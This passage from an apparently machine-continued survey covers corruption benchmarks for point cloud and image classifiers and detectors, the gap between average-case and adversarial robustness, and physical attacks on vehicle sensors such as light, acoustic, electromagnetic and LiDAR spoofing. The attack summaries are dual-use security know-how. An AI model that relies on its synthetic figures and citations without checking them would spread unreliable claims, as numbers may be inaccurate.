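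CMT was the most robust detector in both *MultiCorrupt* and MSC-Bench. In *MultiCorrupt*, it kept 79% of its NDS with fewer LiDAR beams, while the other four models kept 63 to 69%. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggest that CMT is robust because it keeps the data from the two sensors separate for longer and its training includes examples in which one sensor is missing. DeepInteraction, which mixes the two kinds of data early, lost 16% of its NDS with missing cameras, while the others lost 5% or less. TransFusion makes its first guesses about where objects are from the LiDAR alone, which helps to explain why it performs well without cameras but badly with damaged LiDAR scans.

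CMT also used larger images and a different image network than the other detectors in MSC-Bench, so its lead may not come from training with missing sensors. Training the same detector with and without that step would show whether it helps. A more direct remedy is to fine-tune on the simulated failures themselves. In the nuScenes-R experiments, this made fusion models moderately more robust, but they still performed far worse under those failures than on clean data.

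## Abnormal objects: changed shapes, missing points and added points

Even in clear weather and with working sensors, an object can look unlike anything in the training data. A van may hide half of a car, or a vehicle may have an unusual shape. Researchers simulate these cases for single objects and for the cars and pedestrians in driving data.

### Fifteen ways to corrupt one object

ModelNet40-C, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests classifiers that receive 1,024 points from the surface of one computer-designed object. It has 15 corruption types in three groups, with five versions of each type, for a total of 75 corrupted copies of the test set. The score is the error rate, which is not divided by a baseline model's error. The table gives the average for six classifiers with standard training, whose error on clean data averages 7.4%.

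| Group | Average error by corruption type |
|---|---|
| Density | Occlusion 55.0%, LiDAR 71.6%, local density increase 13.8%, local density decrease 13.9%, cutout 14.4% |
| Noise | Uniform 16.4%, Gaussian 15.6%, impulse 33.2%, upsampling 17.6%, background 48.0% |
| Transformation | Rotation 26.9%, shear 16.3%, free-form deformation 16.2%, two other smooth deformations 16.6% and 15.9% |

Occlusion keeps only the points visible from one direction, and the LiDAR corruption also arranges them in scan lines. Cutout deletes clumps of 50 neighbouring points. Upsampling adds points near existing ones, while background noise scatters new points through a box around the object. Shear slants the object, and free-form deformation bends it by moving a grid of 125 control points. Rotations are at most 15 degrees because larger ones can confuse people too.

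### Seven basic operations

Ren and colleagues built ModelNet-C from fewer, simpler operations. They observed that many causes have the same effect on a point cloud. For example, part of an object can be missing because something else hides it, because the object hides part of itself, or because software cropped the scan badly. They reduced these causes to seven operations.

A bench seen from the side and drawn with 12 points can illustrate each kind of change. Six points form the seat and three more form a leg below each end, with neighboring points one unit apart.

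| Operation | Effect on the bench | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Stretches or squashes it, separately in each direction | Factor of up to 1.6 | Factor of up to 2 |
| Rotate | Tips it over slightly | Up to 6° per axis | Up to 30° per axis |
| Jitter | Nudges every point, so the seat becomes bumpy | Standard deviation 0.01 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
| Drop global | Deletes points here and there | 25% of points | 75% of points |
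| Drop local | Deletes a random point and its nearest neighbours | 100 of 1,024 points | 500 of 1,024 points |
| Add global | Puts stray points anywhere around the bench | 10 points | 50 points |
| Add local | Puts a clump of new points around an existing one | 100 points | 500 points |

The jitter figures are relative to an object that fits in a sphere of radius 1.

Global and local dropping differ even when they delete the same number of points. Deleting three of the bench's 12 points at random removes a complete leg only once in 110 tries. Deleting a random point and its two nearest neighbours removes a complete leg in a third of cases. ModelNet-C divides the missing points among one to eight clumps, so the same severity can mean one large hole or several small ones.

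### Results by design

The next table shows accuracy in percent on ModelNet-C, averaged over the five levels. The last column is the mCE, scaled so that the classifier DGCNN scores 100. WOLFMix is a training method.

| Classifier | Clean | Scale | Rotate | Jitter | Drop global | Drop local | Add global | Add local | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.7 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 87.6 | 77.8 | 12.1 | 56.2 | 142 |
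| PointNet++ | 93.0 | 91.8 | 69.8 | 62.8 | 84.1 | 62.7 | 81.9 | 72.7 | 107 |
| DGCNN | 92.6 | 90.6 | 78.5 | 68.4 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 100 |
| PCT | 93.0 | 91.8 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 86.9 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 61.9 | 93 |
| DGCNN with WOLFMix | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 88.1 | 91.6 | 88.6 | 59 |

PointNet, an early design, loses only three percentage points of accuracy when, on average, half of an object's points are removed. But adding 10 to 50 stray points cuts its accuracy from 90.7% to 12.1%, and on ModelNet40-C it mislabels 93.6% of objects with background noise. A likely reason is that PointNet processes each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature. Removing points rarely changes those values much, but a single stray point can replace one of them.

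Most later designs also compare each point with its neighbours, and the definition of a neighbour affects which corruptions they can handle. PointNet++ uses points within a fixed radius, so it ignores stray points further away but finds few neighbours beside a hole. DGCNN always uses the same number of nearest points, so it can reach across a hole but may also include stray points. Ren and colleagues point out that this is why PointNet++ does better when points are added globally and DGCNN does better when they are dropped locally.

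Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of these weaknesses. Nine existing designs scored between 90.7% and 93.9% on clean data, but their mCE ranged from 89 to 142.

### Training on mixed objects

WOLFMix deforms two training objects and then combines parts of them. Training on the combined objects lowers DGCNN's mCE from 100 to 59, though it hardly changes accuracy under scaling. It helps PointNet much less, lowering its mCE from 142 to 118 but also reducing its clean accuracy from 90.7% to 88.4%.

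Some of the gain probably comes from training on objects that resemble the test corruptions. Ren and colleagues forbid training on the seven operations, but a mixed object has still lost some of its own points and gained some from another object. Sun and colleagues make a similar observation about PointCutMix-R, which had the lowest average error of the methods they compared. It merges random points from two objects, so each object's points act as noise for the other. Mintun and colleagues found the same loophole with images.

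Combining PointCutMix-R with adaptation to the corrupted test data gave the lowest error on ModelNet40-C. The combination reduced the error of PCT, a transformer, from 25.5% to 13.9%. Adaptation helped most with the hardest corruptions. On the LiDAR corruption, adaptation alone cut the average error of the six classifiers from 71.6% to 54.1%.

Sun and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the training objects have points shifted to fool the model. This helped little with missing points. DGCNN's average error fell from 25.7% to 13.8% on the noise group but only from 37.4% to 36.8% on the density group. On density, PCT improved by about five percentage points and PointNet did not improve.

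### Why CAD models limit the results

The clean objects in all these tests come from computer-aided design (CAD) models. Their points cover every side, and each object is isolated and scaled to a standard size. A car's LiDAR, by contrast, records only the side of an object facing it, and the number of points depends on the object's distance.

The two corruptions with the highest error on ModelNet40-C, occlusion and LiDAR, imitate the one-sided view that a real scan ordinarily gives. Without them, the average error drops from 26.1% to about 20%. A large part of the measured weakness may therefore come from not having trained the models on scans, which would not apply to a detector trained on real driving data.

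The rankings seem to carry over to real scans of single objects. Ren and colleagues tested their classifiers on ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned objects with leftover background and imprecise cropping. Accuracy on ScanObjectNN correlated strongly with mCE on ModelNet-C and hardly at all with clean accuracy on ModelNet40.

### Noise that depends on distance and angle

Alonso, Li and Li (2025), in *ModelNet40-E*, object that generic corruptions do not resemble real LiDAR noise. Their benchmark places a virtual sensor near each object and makes the noise depend on the distance $r$ to each point and the angle $\theta$ at which the beam hits the surface, where 0 means head-on. The noise has a standard deviation of

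$$\sigma = (a + b\,r)\,\bigl(1 + c\,(1-\cos\theta)\bigr).$$

With mid-range settings for heavy noise ($a = 0.010$, $b = 0.003$, $c = 3$), the noise on a point 2 units away has a standard deviation of 0.016 if the beam hits head-on and 0.04 if it hits at an angle of 60 degrees. The object fits in a box 1 unit wide, so 0.04 is 4% of the box's width. The program also adds a small bias that grows with the angle, and it replaces 4 to 8% of the points with random ones.

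The benchmark records the noise applied to each point, so researchers can also use it to test whether a classifier becomes less confident as its data get worse. Many classifiers do not. Under heavy noise, PointNet++ fell from 91.6% accuracy to 16.2%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points. For PointMLP, a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A system that relies on low confidence as a warning would have missed most of these failures.

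SimpleView, which turns the point cloud into images from several sides, had the lowest clean accuracy of the seven classifiers (85.6%) but the highest accuracy under heavy noise (63.0%). On ModelNet40-C, it was no more robust than the others, so results under one kind of noise may not apply to another. ModelNet40-E also uses CAD objects, and its noise procedure does not remove points on the far side of the object, which a real sensor could not see.

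### Objects in driving scenes

The suite by Dong and colleagues has eight object-level corruptions, which change only what is inside the labelled boxes. Five affect only LiDAR: local density decrease, local cutout and three kinds of local noise. The other three (shear, scale and rotation) change the object's points and its part of the image together. The table also includes the moving-object corruption, which shifts the points inside an object's box and blurs the object in the image. The KITTI-C columns show AP for cars at moderate difficulty, and the nuScenes-C columns show mAP.

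| Corruption | PV-RCNN, KITTI-C | PointPillars, KITTI-C | PointPillars, nuScenes-C | CenterPoint, nuScenes-C | BEVFusion, nuScenes-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.39 | 78.41 | 27.69 | 59.28 | 68.45 |
| Local density decrease | 77.63 | 69.56 | 26.70 | 57.55 | 67.42 |
| Local cutout | 72.29 | 61.80 | 17.97 | 48.36 | 63.41 |
| Local Gaussian noise | 70.44 | 76.58 | 25.93 | 51.13 | 64.34 |
| Local uniform noise | 82.09 | 78.04 | 27.69 | 57.87 | 67.58 |
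| Local impulse noise | 84.03 | 78.43 | 27.67 | 58.49 | 67.91 |
| Shear | 47.72 | 39.63 | 26.34 | 49.57 | 60.72 |
| Scale | 76.81 | 70.29 | 27.29 | 51.13 | 64.57 |
| Rotation | 79.93 | 72.70 | 27.80 | 54.68 | 65.13 |
| Moving object | 54.60 | 50.15 | 19.38 | 44.30 | 51.63 |

PV-RCNN loses 8% of its clean score when objects have fewer points and 14% under local cutout. A car with fewer points looks much like a car further away, and the training data contain many distant cars. Local cutout can remove the corner or edge that shows where the car ends.

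Shear lowers PV-RCNN's score by 43% relative to clean data, mostly because its boxes no longer fit the objects. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, which applies similar corruptions to KITTI, sorted the boxes predicted by eight detectors. Under shear, the share that overlapped a real car too little to count rose from 9.8% to 24.4%, while the share that touched no labelled object stayed at 46.0%. The detectors were still finding the cars but drawing boxes that fit them poorly. Under object-level cutout, the share of poorly fitting boxes rose only to 11.2%, but the share touching no labelled object rose to 51.4%, which suggests that some cars no longer had a box at all. The study calls boxes that touch no labelled object "missed detections", although by its own definition they are false alarms.

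The scoring rules magnify the effect of shear. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide leans so far that its roof is 0.8 m to one side of its wheels. A box that fits tightly around the points is now 2.6 m wide. If the reference box keeps its original width, the IoU is 1.8 divided by 2.6, or 0.69, just below the KITTI-C threshold. The centres are 0.4 m apart, which is within the limits on nuScenes-C. This fits the results for PointPillars, which loses 49% of its score to shear on KITTI-C and 5% on nuScenes-C. Local cutout lowers its score by 21% on KITTI-C and 35% on nuScenes-C.

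Which corruption does more harm also depends on severity. In the KITTI study, the mildest shear lowered AP for cars by 4.0 points and the mildest object-level cutout by 6.0, but at the strongest level shear lowered it by 77.7 points and cutout by 23.6. For pedestrians, cutout did more harm than shear even on average, lowering AP by 20.3 points compared with 16.9.

Cameras help when only the LiDAR data are damaged. Under local cutout, BEVFusion loses 7% of its clean score and CenterPoint loses 18%, because BEVFusion also uses camera images, which still show the whole object. But cameras are a weakness when objects change size. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, falls from 41.65 to 17.64 under the scale corruption, a loss of 58%. It probably predicts that an enlarged car is closer than it is.

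The moving-object corruption greatly lowers scores on both benchmarks. PV-RCNN loses 35% of its score, and CenterPoint and BEVFusion each lose about 25%. Adding a camera doesn't clearly help, since the corruption affects both sensors. On KITTI-C, the fusion model Focals Conv scores 49.14, which is lower than PV-RCNN.

### Which points disappear and where new ones appear

In these benchmarks, dropping and adding points locally comes closest to the effect of an attack that hides an object or creates a false one. The main difference is that the changes are random, whereas an attacker would want to choose them.

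ModelNet-C makes holes in objects by deleting points around randomly chosen centres. On the 12-point bench, deleting a random clump of three points removes a whole leg a third of the time, but an attacker who chooses the centre can remove one every time. Alonso and colleagues cite an attack that uses the classifier's own calculations to find the points it relies on most. ModelNet-C's holes also never remove more than half of an object's points, while the attack Zhang and colleagues simulated removes at least 90% of the points around its target.

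The added points in these benchmarks resemble an attack even less. In ModelNet-C, they form round clumps on the object or scatter around it, and their arrangement never imitates another object. None of Dong and colleagues' eight object-level corruptions adds points. The KITTI study adds them either on existing objects or across the whole scene. Scattering up to one new point for every 20 existing ones lowered AP for cars by only 3.3 points on average. As with simulated crosstalk, the random points rarely resemble an object, so this result is weak evidence of how a detector would respond to a car-shaped cluster in an empty lane.

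The same study tested a filter that deletes points far from their neighbours. It reduced the loss caused by scattered points from 3.3 to 2.4 but increased the average loss over all 25 corruptions from 11.0 to 13.6. Such a filter would probably leave a dense, car-shaped cluster in place.

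## Average performance and worst-case performance

The benchmarks described so far generate their noise, holes and fog mostly at random and average the results. An attacker needs to find only one instance that makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined average and worst-case performance separately and built ImageNet-C to measure only the average.

### An expectation and a minimum

Corruption robustness, as defined earlier, is an expectation: the probability that a classifier $f$ gives an image $x$ its correct label $y$, averaged over corruptions. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum over perturbations $\delta$ that fit within a budget $b$:

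$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The budget limits the size of the perturbation, and $p$ determines how that size is measured. With $p=2$, the size is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any one colour value. As written, the formula uses a single perturbation for all images, the one that does the most harm across them. Researchers usually let the attacker choose a new perturbation for each image and count an image as correct only if no perturbation within the budget makes the classifier mislabel it.

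Suppose a classifier recognises the toucan in a photograph under 999 of 1,000 randomly generated fog patterns. Its average accuracy on that photograph is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0%, because an attacker who can choose the fog will choose the pattern that makes the classifier fail.

The two quantities also cover different changes to the image. The expectation covers a short list of named corruptions, many of them drastic, while the minimum covers every pattern within the attacker's budget, including patterns that no lens or weather would produce. A common budget allows each colour value to change by 4/255, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08, five times as much. If all the corruptions lay within the budget, the worst-case score could not exceed the average. Most lie outside it, so a model can do well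 on either test and badly on the other.

A minimum is also harder to measure than an average. Researchers can estimate an average by sampling, and more samples make the estimate more accurate. They have to search for a minimum, and a poor search can miss it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) points out that computing the minimum exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every test image, which is infeasible for large networks. Published figures for adversarial accuracy are therefore usually upper limits.

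### One chosen direction

A linear classifier shows how much an attacker gains by choosing. It multiplies each of an image's $d$ colour values by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total is above a threshold. If $w$ is the list of weights, a perturbation $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,|w|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $w$. An attacker who knows the weights can line the perturbation up with them, which makes the cosine 1 or −1 and the shift $\varepsilon|w|$.

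A random perturbation is almost at right angles to $w$. The squared cosines of the angles between any direction and the $d$ axes add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of the axes, so each squared cosine averages $1/d$. The typical shift is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,|w|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A chosen perturbation of the same length has $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $d = 224\times224\times3 = 150{,}528$, so the ratio is about 388.

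The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a length of about $0.08\times388$, or 31, before clipping, and typically shifts the score by $0.08\,|w|$. An attacker can produce the same shift with a perturbation of length 0.08. Spread evenly over the image, this perturbation changes each colour value by about 0.0002, a twentieth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

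This calculation assumes that the score is linear, that the attacker knows the weights, that the random perturbation is equally likely to point in any direction, and that colour values can go slightly below 0 or above 1. Fog and blur violate the third assumption because they change images in a few systematic directions, so they may shift the score much more or much less than random noise of the same length. Neural networks are not linear, although Ford and colleagues found that they often behave much like linear models.

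### Three hundred tries

An attacker who knows nothing about the weights can still try again. If each random draw of a corruption has a probability $q$ of making the model fail on a particular scene, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ draws is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a model fails on a randomly drawn scene with probability $q = 1\%$, an attacker has an even chance of finding a failure within 69 independent draws and about a 95% chance within 300. The same model would score 99% on a benchmark made of such scenes.

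This holds only if the draws are independent and the probability is 1% for that scene on every draw. The attacker also has to be able to make 300 attempts, and one failure has to be enough. Someone disturbing the sensors of a passing car may get far fewer tries than someone testing a copy of its software at home.

A benchmark score of 99% is an average, so the risk of failure may not be 1% for each scene. One model with this score might fail on every image in 1% of random draws of the corruption, while another might always fail on 1% of the images and never on the rest. An attacker who can try 300 draws per image would beat the first model on about 95% of images and the second on 1%. ImageNet-C cannot be used to distinguish these models because it contains only one copy of each photograph for each corruption type and severity.

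### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

For a linear classifier, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines exactly how far away the nearest adversarial example is. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $\mu$, about −2.33 for 1%. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the nearest error 0.23 away from the original image. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs with 3,072 colour values each, and a typical copy with this much noise is 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far.

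They then tested whether neural networks follow this formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies and searched for the error nearest to the original image. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther from the images than predicted. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close to the original images as one should expect for networks that sometimes mislabel noisy images.

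The formula is less reliable for single images. In one photograph of a panda, noise with a typical length of about 31 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for the poodle label found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

For images that already contain Gaussian noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that does not assume the model is linear. If any model mislabels a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an image the model mislabels, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When $\sigma$ is 0.1, a model can keep the median distance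 at 0.5 only if it makes fewer than one mistake in about 3.5 million noisy copies.

A model that often fails in Gaussian noise must have adversarial examples near many noisy images, so a bad noise score is good evidence of weakness to attacks. But the theorem gives only a maximum distance to the nearest adversarial example, so a model with very few errors in noise may still have one close by. The theorem also applies only to Gaussian noise, not to fog, missing frames or other corruptions.

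### Training for one kind of robustness and testing the other

Ford and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark to test whether training for one kind of robustness improves the other, as it should if the two are the same. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both raised the average score. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and noise training helped more with noise. Noise training also made the network somewhat more resistant to small adversarial perturbations.

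Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both lowered accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions. At the strongest contrast setting, the adversarially trained network had 55.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it under fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They sorted ImageNet photographs into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish). They then trained one copy of ResNet-18 on ten common perturbations, such as noise, blur, rotation and covered patches, and other copies on adversarial examples. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments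 with ResNet-50.

The table shows accuracy under each change divided by clean accuracy, so 1 means no loss. The attack in the last column has full access to the network.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Contrast | Colour | Shift | Mean of ten | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Ten common perturbations | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
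| Adversarial examples | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The second row is strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a security score. This network was trained on common perturbations and lost almost no performance under them, but the attack defeated it as completely as it defeated the standard network. The training also did not help against attacks prepared on a different network.

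The third row supports a weaker conclusion than independence. Adversarial training left the mean at 0.85, but only because large gains on noise and blur cancelled losses on contrast, colour and shifts. The mean also depends on the choice of perturbations. Laugros and colleagues kept one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because networks that learn to handle one kind usually handle the others too. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur, so gains on noise and blur would count for more in its average. This may partly explain why Ford and colleagues saw the average rise.

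Adversarial logit pairing is a training method meant to protect against small adversarial perturbations. Other researchers had already found ways around it, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with it was much more stable on a small-image version of ImageNet-P, the benchmark of gradually changing images. The model's mean flip probability fell by 41%, and the reshuffling of its five most likely labels fell by 40%.

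This result complicates Ford and colleagues' suggestion to test new defences in Gaussian noise as a sanity check. They ran the check on several published defences that later attacks had defeated, and none improved accuracy in noise. Failing the check is therefore a reason for suspicion, but adversarial logit pairing made a network steadier under common perturbations without making it secure. A network can also fail the check and still be more resistant to small perturbations, as Ford and colleagues found with one trained on handwritten digits.

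### Corruption in part of an image

Networks with different designs can also rank in opposite orders on natural and adversarial tests. *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 14 segmentation models on 500 street scenes from Cityscapes. The natural test divided each image into 256-by-256-pixel squares and applied a corruption from ImageNet-C to a random half of them. The adversarial test altered one patch in the centre of the image and measured accuracy on the pixels outside it.

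In the natural test, the two SegFormer models did best overall. Both are transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other part. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, SegFormer-B1's accuracy was 42.2% inside the noisy squares and 77.7% outside them. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone, a mainly convolutional model, scored 16.3% and 58.1%. The two were about equal on clean images, at 80.9% and 80.6%. The gap was smaller under snow. At its strongest level, both scored between 21% and 23% inside the corrupted squares, and SegFormer-B1 was ahead only outside them, by 74.5% to 66.1%.

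The adversarial test reversed the ranking. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels cut a transformer's accuracy on the untouched pixels from 73% to 25%, or to 17% with a larger attack budget. DeepLabV3 with the ResNet backbone lost much less accuracy. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to the transformer's use of information from the whole image. This lets it use clean regions to interpret corrupted ones, but it also lets a small altered region affect labels everywhere else. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, which limits how far the patch's effect spreads.

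The explanation is plausible, and it fits the result for PSPNet. This convolutional model also gathers context from the whole image, and it lost much of its accuracy to a patch of 200 by 200 pixels. But both transformers in the comparison belong to one family, so the study does not show that transformers in general behave this way.

The adversarial figures also depend on how many attacks the researchers ran. With one attack on a patch of 200 by 200 pixels, the SegFormer models lost about 60% of their accuracy outside the patch. With five attacks in a row, each aimed at the pixels that the earlier ones had missed, they lost about 95%. The 95% figure counts a pixel as wrong if any of the five attacks changed its label, so it describes the worst case for each pixel separately, and no single altered image produced all those errors.

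Some weighted averages of the outputs of a SegFormer and a convolutional model kept most of the convolutional model's resistance to the attack, with considerably fewer errors in noise. A designer who looked only at corruption scores would choose SegFormer by itself.

### Fog and snow fitted to the model

In a third case, between random weather and a free choice of pixels, the image still shows fog or snow but the attacker decides where it is thick. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA from attacks of this kind. Their fog comes from the same diamond-square algorithm as the fog in ImageNet-C, but a search adjusts the algorithm's parameters to make the classifier as wrong as possible, rather than leaving them to chance. For snow, the search sets the intensity and direction of the flakes, while their positions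 remain random.

In the sample images, the flakes became fainter during the search. Light snow in the right pattern did more harm than a heavy random snowfall. These images would have been near the easy end of a corruption benchmark's severity scale, where more snow counts as a harder test.

Kang and colleagues score a model $M$ against an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$:

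$$UAR(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of } M \text{ at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy after training against } A}.$$

The denominator is the accuracy of a network of fixed design trained on that attack, so a score of 100 means the tested model matches that network's accuracy. The overall score is the mean over six attacks, including fog, snow and elastic stretching.

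An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 13.2 overall, and one trained with AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of an image, scored 23.2. AugMix was designed for common corruptions and uses no adversarial examples, so the higher score is evidence of a partial link between robustness to corruptions and resistance to attacks. Both models are still very weak. On optimised fog, ResNet-50's score of 15.8 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 12%, and AugMix's 28.6 to about 21%.

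Adversarial training helped more, raising the overall score from 14.0 to as much as 50.7 in networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. It substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog, and in the tests by Ford and colleagues it reduced performance under random fog. Robustness to one kind of attack was also an unreliable guide to robustness against another. When the team increased the budget for training against changes to single colour values from 4 to 32 brightness steps, the score against that same attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the mean score on the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

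A larger team later rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* under the same title, with more attacks and a simpler score (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). The new version averages a model's accuracy over eight attacks, including snow, pixelation, JPEG compression and a pattern like wood grain. It also reports accuracy when the same eight effects are random, so both figures can be compared with mCE on ImageNet-C (lower mCE is better). All six networks in the table are versions of ResNet-50.

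| Training | mCE | Accuracy, random effects | Accuracy, optimised effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial, limit on total length | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Adversarial, limit per colour value | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

ImageNet-C predicts the random column well, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Its rank correlation with the optimised column is −0.66, because the two adversarially trained networks are the worst on ImageNet-C and the best against optimised effects. Six networks are too few for a precise estimate, and the negative correlation depends on those two. Among the other four, every method that improved mCE also improved accuracy against the attacks, although only from 1.6% to between 3.0% and 4.8%.

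The adversarially trained networks have a poor mCE partly because their clean accuracy is lower, at about 55% compared with 76% for the standard network. As a share of clean accuracy, they lose roughly as much under common corruption as the standard network does, which is consistent with the unchanged mean that Laugros and colleagues found.

The difference between random and optimised effects is clearest with snow. A ResNet-50 correctly labelled 75.2% of a sample of clean images and 74.8% after the program had added random snow. Optimised snow reduced its accuracy to 3.1%. Human raters still chose the right label for 90.0% of images with optimised snow, compared with 95.4% of clean images.

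Kaufmann and colleagues also compared a guided search with repeated guessing. After 1,000 random tries per image, a model's average accuracy over the attacks was still 74.1%. A search using the model's gradients, which indicate how each parameter affects the error, reduced it to 7.2%. If each random try had an independent 1% chance of causing an error, the model would have misclassified almost every image at least once in 1,000 tries. For most images, then, harmful patterns exist but are so rare that random tries seldom find them, and a benchmark that draws one pattern per image will miss nearly all of them.

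General progress in computer vision has helped against optimised effects. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, had an accuracy of 19.2% over the eight attacks, compared with 1.6% for ResNet-50. However, its accuracy against small changes to single colour values was 0%. DINOv2, the best model in the comparison at 27.7%, initially had an accuracy of 15.3% against those small changes, but only because the attack was weak. A stronger search reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

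Combining methods from research on corruption and adversarial robustness looks promising. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was 37.3% accurate against optimised effects. Adding PixMix, an augmentation method, raised this to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% against optimised effects, though with a different network.

The guided search needs access to the model, which a real attacker may not have. But patterns optimised against one network also reduce the accuracy of others, though by less, so an attacker without access can still do much more damage than random snow. Snow optimised against a ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of a small vision transformer to 55.5%, compared with 78.6% under random snow, and that of a small ConvNeXt-V2 to 65.2%, compared with 81.4%.

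## How attacks on sensors differ from accidental corruption

The attacks in the previous section altered the pixels of an image file. Someone standing at the roadside cannot edit a passing car's files. They can only disturb what its sensors record or, if they have broken into the car's internal network, change when the data arrive. They have less freedom than an attacker who can search over pixel values, but they can still choose what a corruption benchmark leaves to chance: which object to affect, where in the frame to do so, when to act, what false structure to introduce and which sensors to target.

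Researchers have demonstrated many attacks of this kind. The 2025 survey *SoK* covers 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. Security researchers use the label SoK, short for "systematization of knowledge", for surveys in general. Two more appeared in 2026. *SoK* by Khan, Islam and Hasan sorts 48 studies of attacks on car perception into 20 methods, and *SoK* by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues analyses the physical weaknesses of sensor hardware that make such attacks possible.

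### Traces in the data

A crude attack with light pushes every pixel to its maximum value, leaving a white image. More selective attacks are possible because most modern cameras read an image row by row, so changing light can affect some rows and not others. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) used this to add fine distortions to images. The distortions hid up to 75% of the objects from one detector and looked less abnormal than a blinded image on several measures. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), the light falls on an object instead of the camera and produces multicoloured stripes in the image.

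Some cameras have an image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement and compensates for it. Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Poltergeist* that sound can make the stabiliser correct for movement that never happened, which blurs the image although the camera is still. *Banshee* (2026) describes a larger effect in cameras on motorised mounts, where the whole view moves so far that tracking software can switch from its target to another object.

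Electromagnetic interference can make parts of an image go missing between the camera and the computer. The software then misreads the colours of the affected rows, which leaves strips of false colour across the picture. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025) added up to 20 simulated strips to driving photographs in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*. With 13 or more strips, three detectors lost over half their average precision.

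An attacker can add points to a LiDAR scan where nothing stands or remove real ones. According to *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors can do both without the attacker sending any signal. Timing attacks delay some images and scans without altering their contents.

The table pairs four attacks with the benchmark corruptions they most resemble.

| Benchmark corruption | How the benchmark sets it | Attack | What the attacker chooses |
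|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, ImageNet-C | Random angle, streak length set by severity | Blur through the stabiliser | Straight, radial or rotational blur, its direction and strength |
| Cutout, nuScenes-C (Dong) | 2 to 10 holes in random places, each with 2% of the points | Removal of one car | Which car, for how long |
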